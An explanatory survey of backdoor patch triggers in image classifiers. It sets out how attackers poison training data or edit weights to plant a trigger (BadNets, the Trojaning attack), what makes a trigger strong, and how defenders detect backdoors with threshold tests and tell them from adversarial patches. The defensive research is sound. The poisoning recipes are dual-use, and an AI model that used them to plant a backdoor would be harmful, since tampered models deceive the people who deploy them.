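# Patch Triggers as Backdoors in Image Classifiers, and the Threshold Tests Used to Detect Them

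## What a patch trigger is and what a detector has to decide

A backdoor, or Trojan, in an image classifier is a hidden rule that ties a visual signal to an answer chosen by an attacker. The signal is called a patch trigger when it is a small pattern in one part of the picture, such as a sticker on a road sign. The classifier gives the attacker's answer when the patch is present, whatever else the picture shows, and is otherwise about as accurate as a classifier without a backdoor. Someone who receives a model, or the data to train one, has to decide from indirect evidence whether such a rule is present. Many detection methods end by computing a number and raising an alarm if it crosses a threshold.

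The classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number per class. The numbers are usually probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest number. A road-sign classifier with three classes might return 0.96 for "stop", 0.03 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "warning", so the predicted label is "stop". An attacker who wants a different label has to make that label's number the highest.

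### The trigger as a formula

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote the placing of a trigger as an operation on each pixel:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the clean image and x' the triggered one. The pattern Δ is an array of colours the same size as the image. The mask m has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, applied to the red, green and blue channels alike. Where m is 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and where m is 1 it takes the pattern's colour. A patch trigger is one whose mask is 0 everywhere except in one small region.

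Suppose a square yellow sticker with red, green and blue values (250, 220, 40) is added to a photograph of a stop sign, where it covers a red pixel with values (180, 20, 30). With m = 1, the pixel becomes the same yellow as the sticker. With m = 0.8, its red value becomes 0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 250 = 236. The same calculation gives 180 for green and 38 for blue, which is a yellow with a little of the sign showing through. Pixels outside the sticker don't change.

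The mask value is the opacity of the patch. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, give it a separate symbol, α, because they consider an attacker who uses clear plastic stickers. (Their tables label it "transparency", but a value of 1.0 means fully opaque.) They also let the patch sit anywhere in the image, provided it fits in whole, and train the model to respond to the trigger in any position, so the attacker doesn't have to place the sticker precisely. Wang and colleagues always put a white square in the bottom right corner, 4 × 4 pixels on a 32 × 32 image of a road sign and 24 × 24 on a 224 × 224 photograph of a face. The patch covers between 1% and 2% of the image in both cases.

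Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list triggers other than patches, including faint patterns blended into the picture, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, and geometric warps. They judge that many of the classical defences work against reusable patches but work poorly when the trigger changes from image to image. An adversarial patch may look just like a trigger on the sign, but it fools a model that nobody has tampered with.

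### The first attacks, and who could carry one out

Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so people pay a cloud service to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) shows how a dishonest service could plant a backdoor. Gu and colleagues pasted a trigger onto copies of some training pictures, changed the labels on those copies, and trained the network on both the originals and the copies. For handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to serve as the trigger.

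They then moved to 8,612 pictures of US road signs and a system that first locates a sign and then classifies it. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each resulting model labelled more than 90% of the stop signs with its trigger as speed-limit signs. Finally, they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

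*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, presented by Liu, Ma and colleagues in February 2018, removed the need for the training data. The attacker downloads a published model and chooses the outline of a patch, together with a neuron inside the network that responds easily to pixels within that outline. An optimization procedure adjusts the colours in the outline until the neuron fires strongly (in the paper's illustration, its value rises from 0.1 to 10). The attacker therefore controls only the trigger's shape and position. To replace the training images, the attacker computes an image for each class that the model assigns to that class with high confidence. The attacker then retrains the later layers on these images, with and without the patch, and publishes the modified model.

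Liu and colleagues ran the attack on a laptop and tested it on faces, speech, text and driving. They report that on average it added 2.35% to the error on the original data, while 96.58% of the stamped inputs produced the attacker's chosen output.

Together, the two papers cover most of the people who could plant a backdoor. A data supplier can add poisoned images to a dataset that someone else trains on, or post them online for a scraper to find. A training service controls the data, the labels and the training procedure. A model publisher can tamper with a finished network and post it as an improved version. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call the trainer's position full control and the data supplier's partial control. The difference matters to the defender because, on their account, only an honest trainer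 can inspect the training set.

Retraining a suspect model for a new task doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign model and retrained its last layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of Swedish signs with the trigger from the US model. When they started from a clean US model instead, the trigger lowered accuracy much less, from 72.7% to 70.2%.

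### Why an accuracy test misses the backdoor

The *target class* is the class that the trigger makes the model predict, which is "speed limit" in the road-sign attack. Most attacks use the same target class for every picture. Gu and colleagues also tried a version on digits in which the trigger made the model classify each digit as the next one up. An attacker can also make the trigger work only on pictures of a single class.

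The *poisoning rate* is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Wang and colleagues used 10% to 20% when they reproduced the BadNets attack. Much lower rates can also work. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that used a pair of black-framed glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned image in 10,000.

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues define it this way, but *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) also counts images that already belonged to the target class. With ten equally common classes and a perfect classifier, a sticker that does nothing scores 0% under the first definition and 10% under the second. The difference is negligible for a trigger that nearly always works.

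*Clean accuracy* is the share of images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The figures below include both clean accuracy and the attack success rate.

| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, Trojaned model | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US road signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% | Gu and colleagues |
| US road signs, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% | Gu and colleagues |
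| German road signs, white square | 96.83% | 96.51% | 97.40% | Wang and colleagues |
| Faces of 65 people, white square | 98.31% | 95.69% | 97.03% | Wang and colleagues |
| German road signs, random-coloured patches | 92.67% | 92.05% | 99.97% | Harikumar and colleagues |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10), random-coloured patches | 67.07% | 65.32% | 99.76% | Harikumar and colleagues |

In the usual acceptance test, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the buyer keeps back some labelled pictures and accepts the model if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed figure. None of those pictures contains the trigger, so the test never activates the backdoor and gives the buyer almost no information about it. In their digit experiment, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used for the trigger is dark in every ordinary image, so no ordinary image could contain the trigger by chance.

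The small loss of accuracy rarely reveals the attack. Harikumar and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 Trojaned models. On German road signs, the two groups' average accuracies differed by 0.62 points, while the standard deviation was 0.52 points among the clean models and 1.75 among the Trojaned ones. The groups overlap, and a buyer normally has no clean model to compare with anyway. Some attacks reduce accuracy more, though. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which might well have made a user suspicious if they knew what accuracy to expect for that class.

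Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A 4 × 4 black-and-white patch has 65,536 possible patterns and 841 possible positions on a 32 × 32 image, which makes about 55 million combinations before counting variations in colour, size or opacity. A detector therefore needs a more efficient search, or it has to look for side effects of the backdoor.

### Which tests are open to which defender

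The tests differ in what they score. A *batch-level test* scores a group of images, such as all the training pictures labelled "speed limit" or the last few hundred pictures from a camera. A *per-image test* scores one incoming picture. A *validation-level test* scores the model itself, usually from its behaviour on clean images that the defender has kept back.

Surveys often sort the same methods by sample, dataset and model, as do Guo and colleagues and *OCGEC* (2023). *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) first separates data from models and then training data from test data. These schemes mostly match the one above, but a test on a run of live pictures is batch-level by the definition here, while a survey would probably group it with defences that examine inputs.

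What the defender holds settles most of the choice:

| The defender holds | Possible tests | Subject of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The training images | Batch-level test on each class | The training set, and sometimes single images in it |
| A running model and its live inputs | Per-image test on each input, or batch-level test on a run of inputs | The incoming images |
| The model and some clean images | Validation-level test, for instance by trigger inversion | The model, and often its target class |
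| The model alone | Test on the weights, or on inputs that the defender generates | The model |

Trigger inversion uses optimization to search for the smallest pattern that, when added to clean images, makes the model assign them to a given class. It usually needs white-box access, which means the defender can see the model's weights and internal signals. A defender with black-box access can only submit images and read the model's outputs.

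Popovic and colleagues argue that a buyer's position is often worse than detection papers assume. In their example, a developer wants to put a third party's model into a safety-critical system. The developer can't wait for live inputs to check the model, because a user could be harmed first. The seller keeps the training data and provides one copy of the model, perhaps as a sealed program, with a few clean samples. Among the more than twenty techniques they compare, they name two earlier ones, AEVA and B3D, that work under all these conditions. Both assume a patch trigger with a single target.

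Some detectors also need a collection of clean and Trojaned models to learn from. According to *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), two such methods train on pools of over 1,000 models, which takes a lot of computation.

A defender who can test either the model or its inputs has some reason to test the model first. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) points out that per-image checks can reject many harmless images when the model is clean, and it recommends testing the model as the first defense. A per-image check that caught every trigger would, however, let a defender use even a Trojaned model safely.

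### Thresholds and error rates

A detection test computes a score and compares it with a threshold to reach a decision. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one such test for models that find and label several objects in one picture. The test runs the model on a validation set, counts the raw predictions for each class before duplicates are discarded, and flags the model if the shift in those counts exceeds a preset value. Other tests treat low scores as suspicious and flag those below the threshold.

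A detector's *true positive rate* is the share of Trojaned items it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of clean items it flags. Guo and colleagues report the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) treats the false positive rate as a measure of usability, because a filter that rejects many clean images makes the model it protects less useful.

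Suppose a test gives five Trojaned models the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives five clean models the scores 0.65, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. A high score is suspicious.

| Threshold | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.28 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

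Lowering the threshold catches more Trojaned models but also flags more clean ones. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the *AUC*, measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen Trojaned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. In the example, the Trojaned model has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 22/25 = 0.88. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing.

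A defender cannot choose a threshold from the AUC alone, and an error rate that is acceptable for one kind of test can be unacceptable for another. A validation-level test with a false positive rate of 1% wrongly rejects one clean model in a hundred. A per-image test with the same rate raises about 100 false alarms a day on a camera that takes 10,000 clean pictures daily.

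## How a patch becomes a backdoor and what traces it leaves

A network learns a patch trigger in the same way as it learns everything else, by adjusting its weights to lower a *loss*. The loss on an image is large when the network gives a low probability to the label that comes with it. For a poisoned training set, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the quantity that training lowers as a sum of two parts:

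total loss = Σ loss(clean images, true labels) + Σ loss(patched images, target label)

The training algorithm itself can stay exactly as it was. The attacker only has to supply the images in the second part.

### Why the network relies on the patch

A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the picture's label. Suppose a training set has 50,000 pictures in ten classes, and 150 of them show dogs, cars and other things with a white square in the corner and the label "airplane". Partway through training, the network gives each clean picture's label a probability of 0.99, so the loss is 0.01 per clean picture, or about 500 in total. It gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.001 on each patched picture, so the loss is 6.9 per patched picture, or about 1,040 in total. The patched pictures are 0.3% of the training set but account for two thirds of the remaining loss.

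To see how training removes that loss, take a simplified network whose last layer scores "airplane" by adding up features, each multiplied by a weight. The slope of the loss with respect to one of these weights is

∂loss/∂w = Σ (p − y)·φ

where the sum runs over all the training pictures. Here φ is the strength of the feature in a picture, p is the probability of "airplane", and y is 1 if the label is "airplane" and 0 otherwise. Training moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

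For a feature that detects the white square, φ is 0 on every clean picture, so only the patched pictures contribute to the sum. On those, p − y is close to −1, so each one raises the weight. The patched dogs also raise the weight of a feature that detects fur, but thousands of clean dogs lower it again as soon as the network starts to mistake them for airplanes. Relying on the square is therefore the fastest way to lower the loss on the patched pictures, and training on the clean pictures does not reverse it.

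Suppose that a picture of a dog scores 6 for "dog" and 0 for "airplane", and that the square adds 10 to the score for "airplane". With only these two classes, the network gives "airplane" a probability of about 0.2% without the square and 98% with it. The square has to add this much to outweigh the strong evidence for other classes in the patched pictures.

In a real network, the earlier layers must first learn to detect the trigger, which is easy for a solid patch and harder for a subtle change to the whole picture. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) had to raise the poisoning rate on one dataset from 0.3% to 2% for two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, because the networks had difficulty learning them at the lower rate.

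The argument also depends on the patch being rare in ordinary pictures. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) gives this as a condition for an effective trigger. If clean pictures often contained white squares, training on them would pull the weight back down. A model can also learn a shortcut without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds.

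### How few patched images are enough

In a study published in October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks across four datasets and three network architectures. The figures below are for the BadNets attack, which uses a fixed patch, on ResNet18, a widely used image network.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, benign model | Clean accuracy, 0.3% poisoned | Attack success, 0.3% poisoned | Attack success, 5% poisoned |
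|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 73.3% | 73.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 59.2% | 59.1% | 94.0% | 99.97% |
| Imagenette (10 classes) | 87.7% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, 0.3% is 150 of the 50,000 training images. Poisoning that many was enough for the attack to succeed every time, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. The poisoned models are slightly more accurate on two of the datasets, presumably by chance.

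The 86.7% on Imagenette comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained the 5% model on CIFAR-10 with four other random seeds, its clean accuracy and attack success varied by less than half a percentage point. They did not repeat that check at the lower rate on Imagenette, where attack success was far from complete and might vary more.

### What makes a patch strong or weak

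In December 2020, Pang, Zhang and colleagues ran eight attacks under the same conditions in *TROJANZOO*. Opacity had a larger effect than size. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, an opaque 3 × 3 patch succeeded 94.5% of the time, while one with an opacity of 0.2 succeeded 72.4% of the time. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, an opaque 3 × 3 patch succeeded 90.0% of the time, although it covered only about 0.02% of the picture. A 7 × 7 patch with an opacity of 0.2 succeeded 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

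Pang and colleagues found that enlarging a faint patch on CIFAR-10 images from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels raised the success rate of most attacks by less than 10%. They then reduced the trigger to one opaque pixel. BadNets reached a 95.1% success rate, and five of the seven attacks they could test with this trigger exceeded 95%, with a loss of clean accuracy of at most 5%. Gu and colleagues had already used a one-pixel trigger on handwritten digits, and Pang and colleagues extended the result to colour images and several other attacks.

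Abad and colleagues found size more important, with more influence on the attack's success than the poisoning rate had. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because one compares size with opacity and the other compares it with the poisoning rate. The set-ups also differ. Abad and colleagues enlarged the pictures, to 128 × 128 for CIFAR-10, and studied only transfer learning, in which the user adapts a pretrained network and typically leaves its early layers unchanged. If its early layers aren't retrained, a network can't learn a new detector for a tiny patch. This probably makes size matter more, though neither paper tests that explanation.

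A trigger's position matters mainly when it differs between training and use. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) and *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) both report that moving a small square trigger away from its training position, or changing its colour values, considerably affected the attack success rate. The network had apparently learned a particular pattern in a particular place.

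An attacker can vary the position during training, as Harikumar and colleagues did, but this gives the network a harder task. Karra and colleagues trained 2,160 networks on handwritten digits to classify a 4 with a trigger as a 5. They accepted a network only if it scored at least 95% on both clean and triggered pictures. For one of their two patterns, without rotation, the counts were as follows:

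| Trigger position | Accepted networks at 5% poisoning | Accepted networks at 50% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 45 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Random | 41 of 45 | 6 of 45 |

More poisoned data made the results worse when the trigger's position varied. Triggers with both low opacity and a random position are also weak. In tests by Pang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an attack with randomly placed triggers succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 72.4% for BadNets at the same opacity.

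A higher poisoning rate usually makes the backdoor more reliable but lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The attacks that Abad and colleagues surveyed used rates from 0.5% to 50%. Pang and colleagues found that an attacker can often raise attack success a lot while losing little clean accuracy. With a solid patch the trade-off can nearly disappear, as in the CIFAR-10 results above, where raising the rate beyond 0.3% brought no further gain.

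Architecture makes little difference to a strong patch. Tajalli and colleagues obtained 100% success with BadNets on ResNet18, on VGG16, an older design, and on ViT-Small, a vision transformer. By contrast, the success rate of an attack that slightly warps the whole picture fell from 98.5% on ResNet18 to 22.1% on ViT-Small. With weaker triggers, Pang and colleagues found ResNet the most vulnerable of three designs and VGG the least. They suggest that a network that extracts useful features well also passes on the trigger well. Abad and colleagues found AlexNet, an early image network, more resistant than the other designs they tried.

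How the user later retrains the model also affects the backdoor. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, retraining only the part the user had added left BadNets' attack success almost unchanged, at 72.3%. Retraining the whole network reduced it to 30.4%, which weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

### How researchers build models with known triggers

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need models that they know to be clean or backdoored. Karra and colleagues wrote software that generates such models in bulk. One module inserts triggers into pictures and changes the labels, and another trains networks on the resulting data. The software then measures accuracy on clean pictures, on triggered pictures, and on clean pictures from the classes that carried the trigger in training. The last measurement shows whether the network still classifies those classes correctly without the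 trigger.

Reese and colleagues describe how the evaluation team of TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting Trojans, built its image classifiers. In the early rounds, the team combined a foreground object, such as a traffic sign, with a background, such as a street scene, and added a coloured polygon to either one as the trigger. It then relabelled these pictures and trained the network as in BadNets.

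Many of these triggers work on only one class. A red polygon might make the network classify pictures of class 2 as class 3 but have no effect on pictures of class 5. To learn this behaviour, the network also trains on pictures from other classes that contain the polygon but keep their correct labels. These counterexamples, which a simple attack lacks, force the network to use both the polygon and the content of the picture. The same method produces triggers that work only in one location or only in one colour. Some models contained as many as four triggers, each with its own source and target class.

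Labelling a model "clean" or "Trojaned" doesn't guarantee a fair test. A badly trained clean model may confuse two classes so often that a detector reports a backdoor, and an adversarial patch can also change a clean model's prediction. The team therefore trained the models to be accurate and reasonably robust to adversarial examples, but Reese and colleagues report that false positives remained a major problem throughout the programme. The February 2021 image round contained 1,583 models. The team left out another 1,835 because they weren't accurate enough or weren't needed.

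The weights a network starts from also affect how easily a backdoor can be detected. In the early rounds, each network started from different random weights. Later, the team inserted triggers into pretrained models, which changed their weights only slightly. This made some detection problems easier, especially for methods that examine weights, so a good result on these models may not carry over to models trained independently.

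### Where the backdoor leaves traces

Tajalli and colleagues call a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour a *footprint*, and they measure it in the image, the features and the weights. The features are the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, from which it computes the class scores. In their summary, they rate the footprint of patch and blend attacks as low to mixed in the image and high in the features and weights.

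The individual scores vary more. In the table below, 0 is the smallest footprint among the attacks on the same dataset and 1 is the largest. Each figure is an average over all the models Trojaned with that attack.

| Attack | Trigger | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Picture blended into the image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Patch | Patches, with training data designed to keep triggered and clean features close | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
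| DFBA | Fixed patch, with the backdoor written directly into the weights | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The description "high" in the weights thus fits BadNets much better than Blend. These scores also compare Trojaned models with one another, so 0.69 doesn't measure how far a BadNets model is from a clean one.

A patch changes very few pixels but changes them a lot, so the size of its trace in the image depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, BadNets changes the pixel values by a total of 13.2, compared with 230 for Blend, but its largest change to a single value is 0.81, compared with 0.19 for Blend.

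The silhouette score is one measure of how well triggered and clean images separate in the features. It compares each image's average distance from its own group with its average distance from the other group. If the distances are 2 and 4, the score is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.36 when the poisoning rate dropped from 5% to 0.3%. A second measure, the distance between the two distributions, rose from 2.01 to 2.54, so a lower poisoning rate doesn't shrink the trace on every measure.

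A small feature footprint can also mean that the attack failed. Six of the eight Adap-Patch models had an attack success rate below 60%. To check whether failure explained the small footprint, Tajalli and colleagues retrained a model 14 times in a setting where the attack had worked. Attack success stayed above 70% and the silhouette score stayed low, at 0.20 or less, so in that setting at least, the small footprint was not a sign of a failed backdoor.

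The weights are harder to read. A convolutional network processes a picture through many *channels*, each of which responds to some pattern. One measure, the UCLC, gives an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input. Another, the TAC, records how much a channel's output changes when the trigger appears. Tajalli and colleagues combine them:

TUP = (TAC in the Trojaned model ÷ TAC in a clean model) × UCLC

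If the trigger changes a channel by 6 in the Trojaned model and by 2 in the clean one, and the UCLC is 5, the TUP is 15. A channel with a high TUP both responds to the trigger and can influence the prediction. On CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, the average TUP was 16.2 for BadNets and 3.7 for Blend.

Only the UCLC can be computed from the weights alone, and BadNets changes it little. On CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, the UCLC was 6.59 for the BadNets model and 6.09 for the benign model, a difference of about 8%, while retraining with another seed typically changes it by about 17%. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly lower for the BadNets model than for the benign one. Most of the "high" footprint of BadNets in the weights can therefore be measured only by someone who already has the trigger.

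A small trigger footprint in one place is a poor predictor of the trigger's footprints elsewhere. This finding is better supported than the general rule that the paper's title suggests, which is that triggers with small footprints in the image have large ones inside the network. The evidence for that rule is weak. Across 76 models, the average rank correlation between footprints in the image and in the weights was −0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.07.

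Tajalli and colleagues also tested whether existing defences use these footprints. They ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, adjusted for the dataset and the original attack success rate, and correlated the remaining variation in each footprint with the outcome of each defence. The results of methods that reconstruct the trigger correlated most strongly with the image footprint. For methods that look for poisoned samples, the strongest correlation was with the feature footprint, and for methods that prune or repair the network, it was with the footprint in the weights. No single footprint predicted the outcome of every defence. A defence that finds no backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, since the backdoor may have left its trace somewhere the defence doesn't measure.

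### Which test measures which trace

Pang and colleagues listed the most active neurons for clean pictures and for triggered ones, then calculated the fraction of listed neurons that appeared on only one list. This was 0.03 for a benign model and 0.59 for a BadNets model, so the trigger activates a largely different set of neurons in the BadNets model.

The same study mapped which pixels contributed to the target class. Adding the trigger changed this map by 0.12% in a benign model and by 8.52% in a Trojaned one, which fits the idea that the patch influences the classification more than the rest of the picture does.

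A small change can move almost any picture into the target class because the trigger itself is only a few pixels. When Pang and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to a BadNets model with a nine-pixel trigger, the mask values of the recovered pattern summed to only 4.98. That pattern overlapped the real trigger without matching it, so the model evidently responds to patterns other than the attacker's exact patch.

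All of these measurements except the last use the trigger, so a defender who has never seen the trigger has to look for the same traces indirectly.

| Trace | What the defender can measure without the trigger | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Separated features | Whether training images with the same label form two groups inside the network | Batch-level test |
| Dominance over image content | Whether the label persists when the defender mixes the image with clean ones, or changes when they cover a small area | Per-image test |
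| Short path to one class | Whether one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others to attract clean images | Validation-level test by trigger inversion |
| Unusual weights | Whether a few channels or weights differ sharply from the rest, or from those of known clean models | Validation-level test on the weights |

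## Telling a Trojan trigger from an adversarial patch

A defender who finds a patch that changes a classifier's answer has to work out why it works. Someone may have tampered with the model to plant the patch as a trigger. But an attacker can also design a patch that fools a clean model, and a clean model can learn a shortcut from ordinary data that works much like a planted trigger.

### How an adversarial patch works

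In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a table with a banana on it, and a VGG16 network classified the picture as a banana with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the network classified the new picture as a toaster with 99% confidence. Nobody had changed the network's weights or its training data.

Most earlier adversarial examples changed the pixels of one particular picture by small amounts, so the attacker had to compute a new change for every picture. Brown and colleagues replaced part of the picture completely and looked for a single pattern that would work in any scene. They chose the patch p that maximizes

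E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

ŷ is the target class, and A(p, x, l, t) is the picture x with the patch p, rotated or resized by t, pasted over the pixels at location l. E is the average over randomly drawn pictures, locations and transformations. At each step, the procedure pastes the patch into some pictures at random, computes the probability of the target class, and adjusts the patch's colours, but not the network's weights, to raise the average logarithm of that probability.

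The logarithm favours patches that work in every placement. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 in three placements, and another gives 0.5 in all three. The first has the higher average probability, 0.60 against 0.50, but its average logarithm is −1.61 and the other's is −0.69. The second patch therefore scores higher on the objective, which heavily penalizes the first patch's failure in the third placement.

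A BadNets attack plants a backdoor by using training to change the model's weights while the pattern stays fixed, whereas an adversarial patch attack optimizes the pattern and leaves the weights unchanged.

Brown and colleagues tested their patches on five ImageNet classifiers, with 400 random pictures for each patch size. They optimized some patches on the model they attacked and others on all five models together. For a black-box test, they optimized a patch on four models and tried it on the fifth. The control, a photograph of a real toaster, did much worse than the optimized patches. The researchers argue that a classifier learns to find the most salient object in a picture, because it has to give one label even when there are several objects, and that the patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

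### The two attacks compared

| | Patch trigger | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before the model is in use, during data collection, training or a later edit of the weights | After training, possibly years later |
| What the attacker alters | The model, usually through its training data, and later the picture | Only the picture |
| Who chooses the pattern | The attacker, almost freely | An optimization procedure, within a shape, size and disguise that the attacker sets |
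| Size | As little as one pixel on small pictures | Usually larger, especially if it must work on models the attacker has not seen |
| Effect of retraining | Training from scratch on clean data removes the backdoor, but fine-tuning may not | The old patch may stop working, but the attacker can optimize a new one |

Some attacks fall between the two columns. The Trojaning attack of 2018, for instance, plants a trigger whose colours come from an optimization procedure.

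The difference in size doesn't always hold. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, that made a clean VGG16 classify 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as the target class. They compare it with a planted trigger that covered 4.6% and conclude that the clean model's weakness is easier to exploit. However, the attacker chose the size of that trigger, and planted triggers can be far smaller, such as the 3 × 3 patch of Pang and colleagues.

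Retraining against the weakness itself is more promising than ordinary retraining. Tao and colleagues searched a clean model for patches and other transformations that fool it, then retrained it on pictures altered in those ways. They report that this removed the weaknesses they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. They also cite earlier work in which making a model robust to small changes in pixel values had little effect on weaknesses of this kind.

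### Trying the patch on a clean model

A defender who has the suspect patch can place it on pictures and run them through another model that somebody else trained for the same task. A planted trigger works because of what the Trojaned model learned in training, so it should have little effect on a model without that training. *BackWeak* (2025) reports that a white 5 × 5 square on CIFAR-10 pictures had a negligible effect on benign models but became highly effective after fine-tuning had planted a backdoor.

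To run the test, the defender takes pictures from outside the target class that all the models classify correctly. They paste the patch on each one at the same size and position, and count how often each model gives the target class. They repeat the count with a plain patch of the same size, because any patch hides part of the picture and can cause errors. Suppose the suspect model assigns 194 of 200 patched pictures to "speed limit", three clean models assign 3, 5 and 2, and all four models assign almost none of the pictures with the plain patch to that class. The suspect patch then has a specific effect on the suspect model that it doesn't have on the clean ones.

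If the patch also works on clean models, a backdoor isn't needed to explain its effect on the suspect model. The patch may show features of the target class, or an attacker may have designed it to transfer between models. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) is a dataset of patches optimized on several models at once so that they also cause errors on others. Transfer doesn't rule out a backdoor, though. *BackWeak* notes that the attacks it compares itself with use triggers that resemble strong adversarial perturbations, and such triggers may affect even a clean model. The comparison model could also contain the same backdoor if both developers used the same poisoned dataset or pretrained weights. Testing several comparison models with different origins makes a shared backdoor less likely.

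If the patch fails on every model, including the suspect one, the defender may have reproduced it badly. A planted trigger can depend on its position or colour, or work only on pictures from one class, so it makes sense to repeat the test with the patch in its original position and on pictures of the original class.

A patch that works only on the suspect model is hard to classify, because it could be a planted trigger or an adversarial patch optimized against that one model. Brown and colleagues optimized a patch on five networks and tested it in a third-party phone app, where it had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They hadn't optimized it for printing, which may also have weakened it. A patch optimized on a single network would probably transfer even less well.

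Invented figures illustrate how little the defender learns in this case. Suppose that 95% of planted triggers fail on clean models, as do 80% of adversarial patches made for one model. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, a failure to transfer raises the probability of a planted trigger from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. Successful transfer instead lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. With these figures, successful transfer is much stronger evidence against a planted trigger than failure is for one.

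### What else the defender can check

The pattern itself is evidence. A plain white square or a yellow note has no detail that an optimizer could have tuned, so if it reliably produces one particular class, the model probably learned that response in training. Reese and colleagues tested this on traffic-sign classifiers from the TrojAI programme by replacing optimized patches with a black patch, a patch of random noise, or a picture of a sign the model hadn't learned. On the image background, black and noise patches were completely ineffective at every size. On the sign itself, small patches of noise or of the unknown sign had success rates below 10% in almost every case. Small black patches sometimes did better, so a plain pattern isn't conclusive evidence of a Trojan, but the optimized patch was always the most effective.

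An intricate pattern is weaker evidence that a patch is adversarial, since a planted trigger may also have an optimized pattern. An attacker can also disguise an adversarial patch. Brown and colleagues constrained one to resemble a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness.

The training data can settle the question if the defender can get it. If the patch appears in pictures of many different things, all with the target label, that is strong evidence of poisoning. Finding no copies is weaker evidence against a backdoor, because a dishonest trainer can hand over a clean dataset or edit the weights after training. The defender can also retrain the model several times from the data. If the patch works on all the new models, the cause is in the data, either poison or a natural shortcut. If it works on none of them, the explanation is probably an adversarial patch made for the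 original model or tampering that left no trace in the data.

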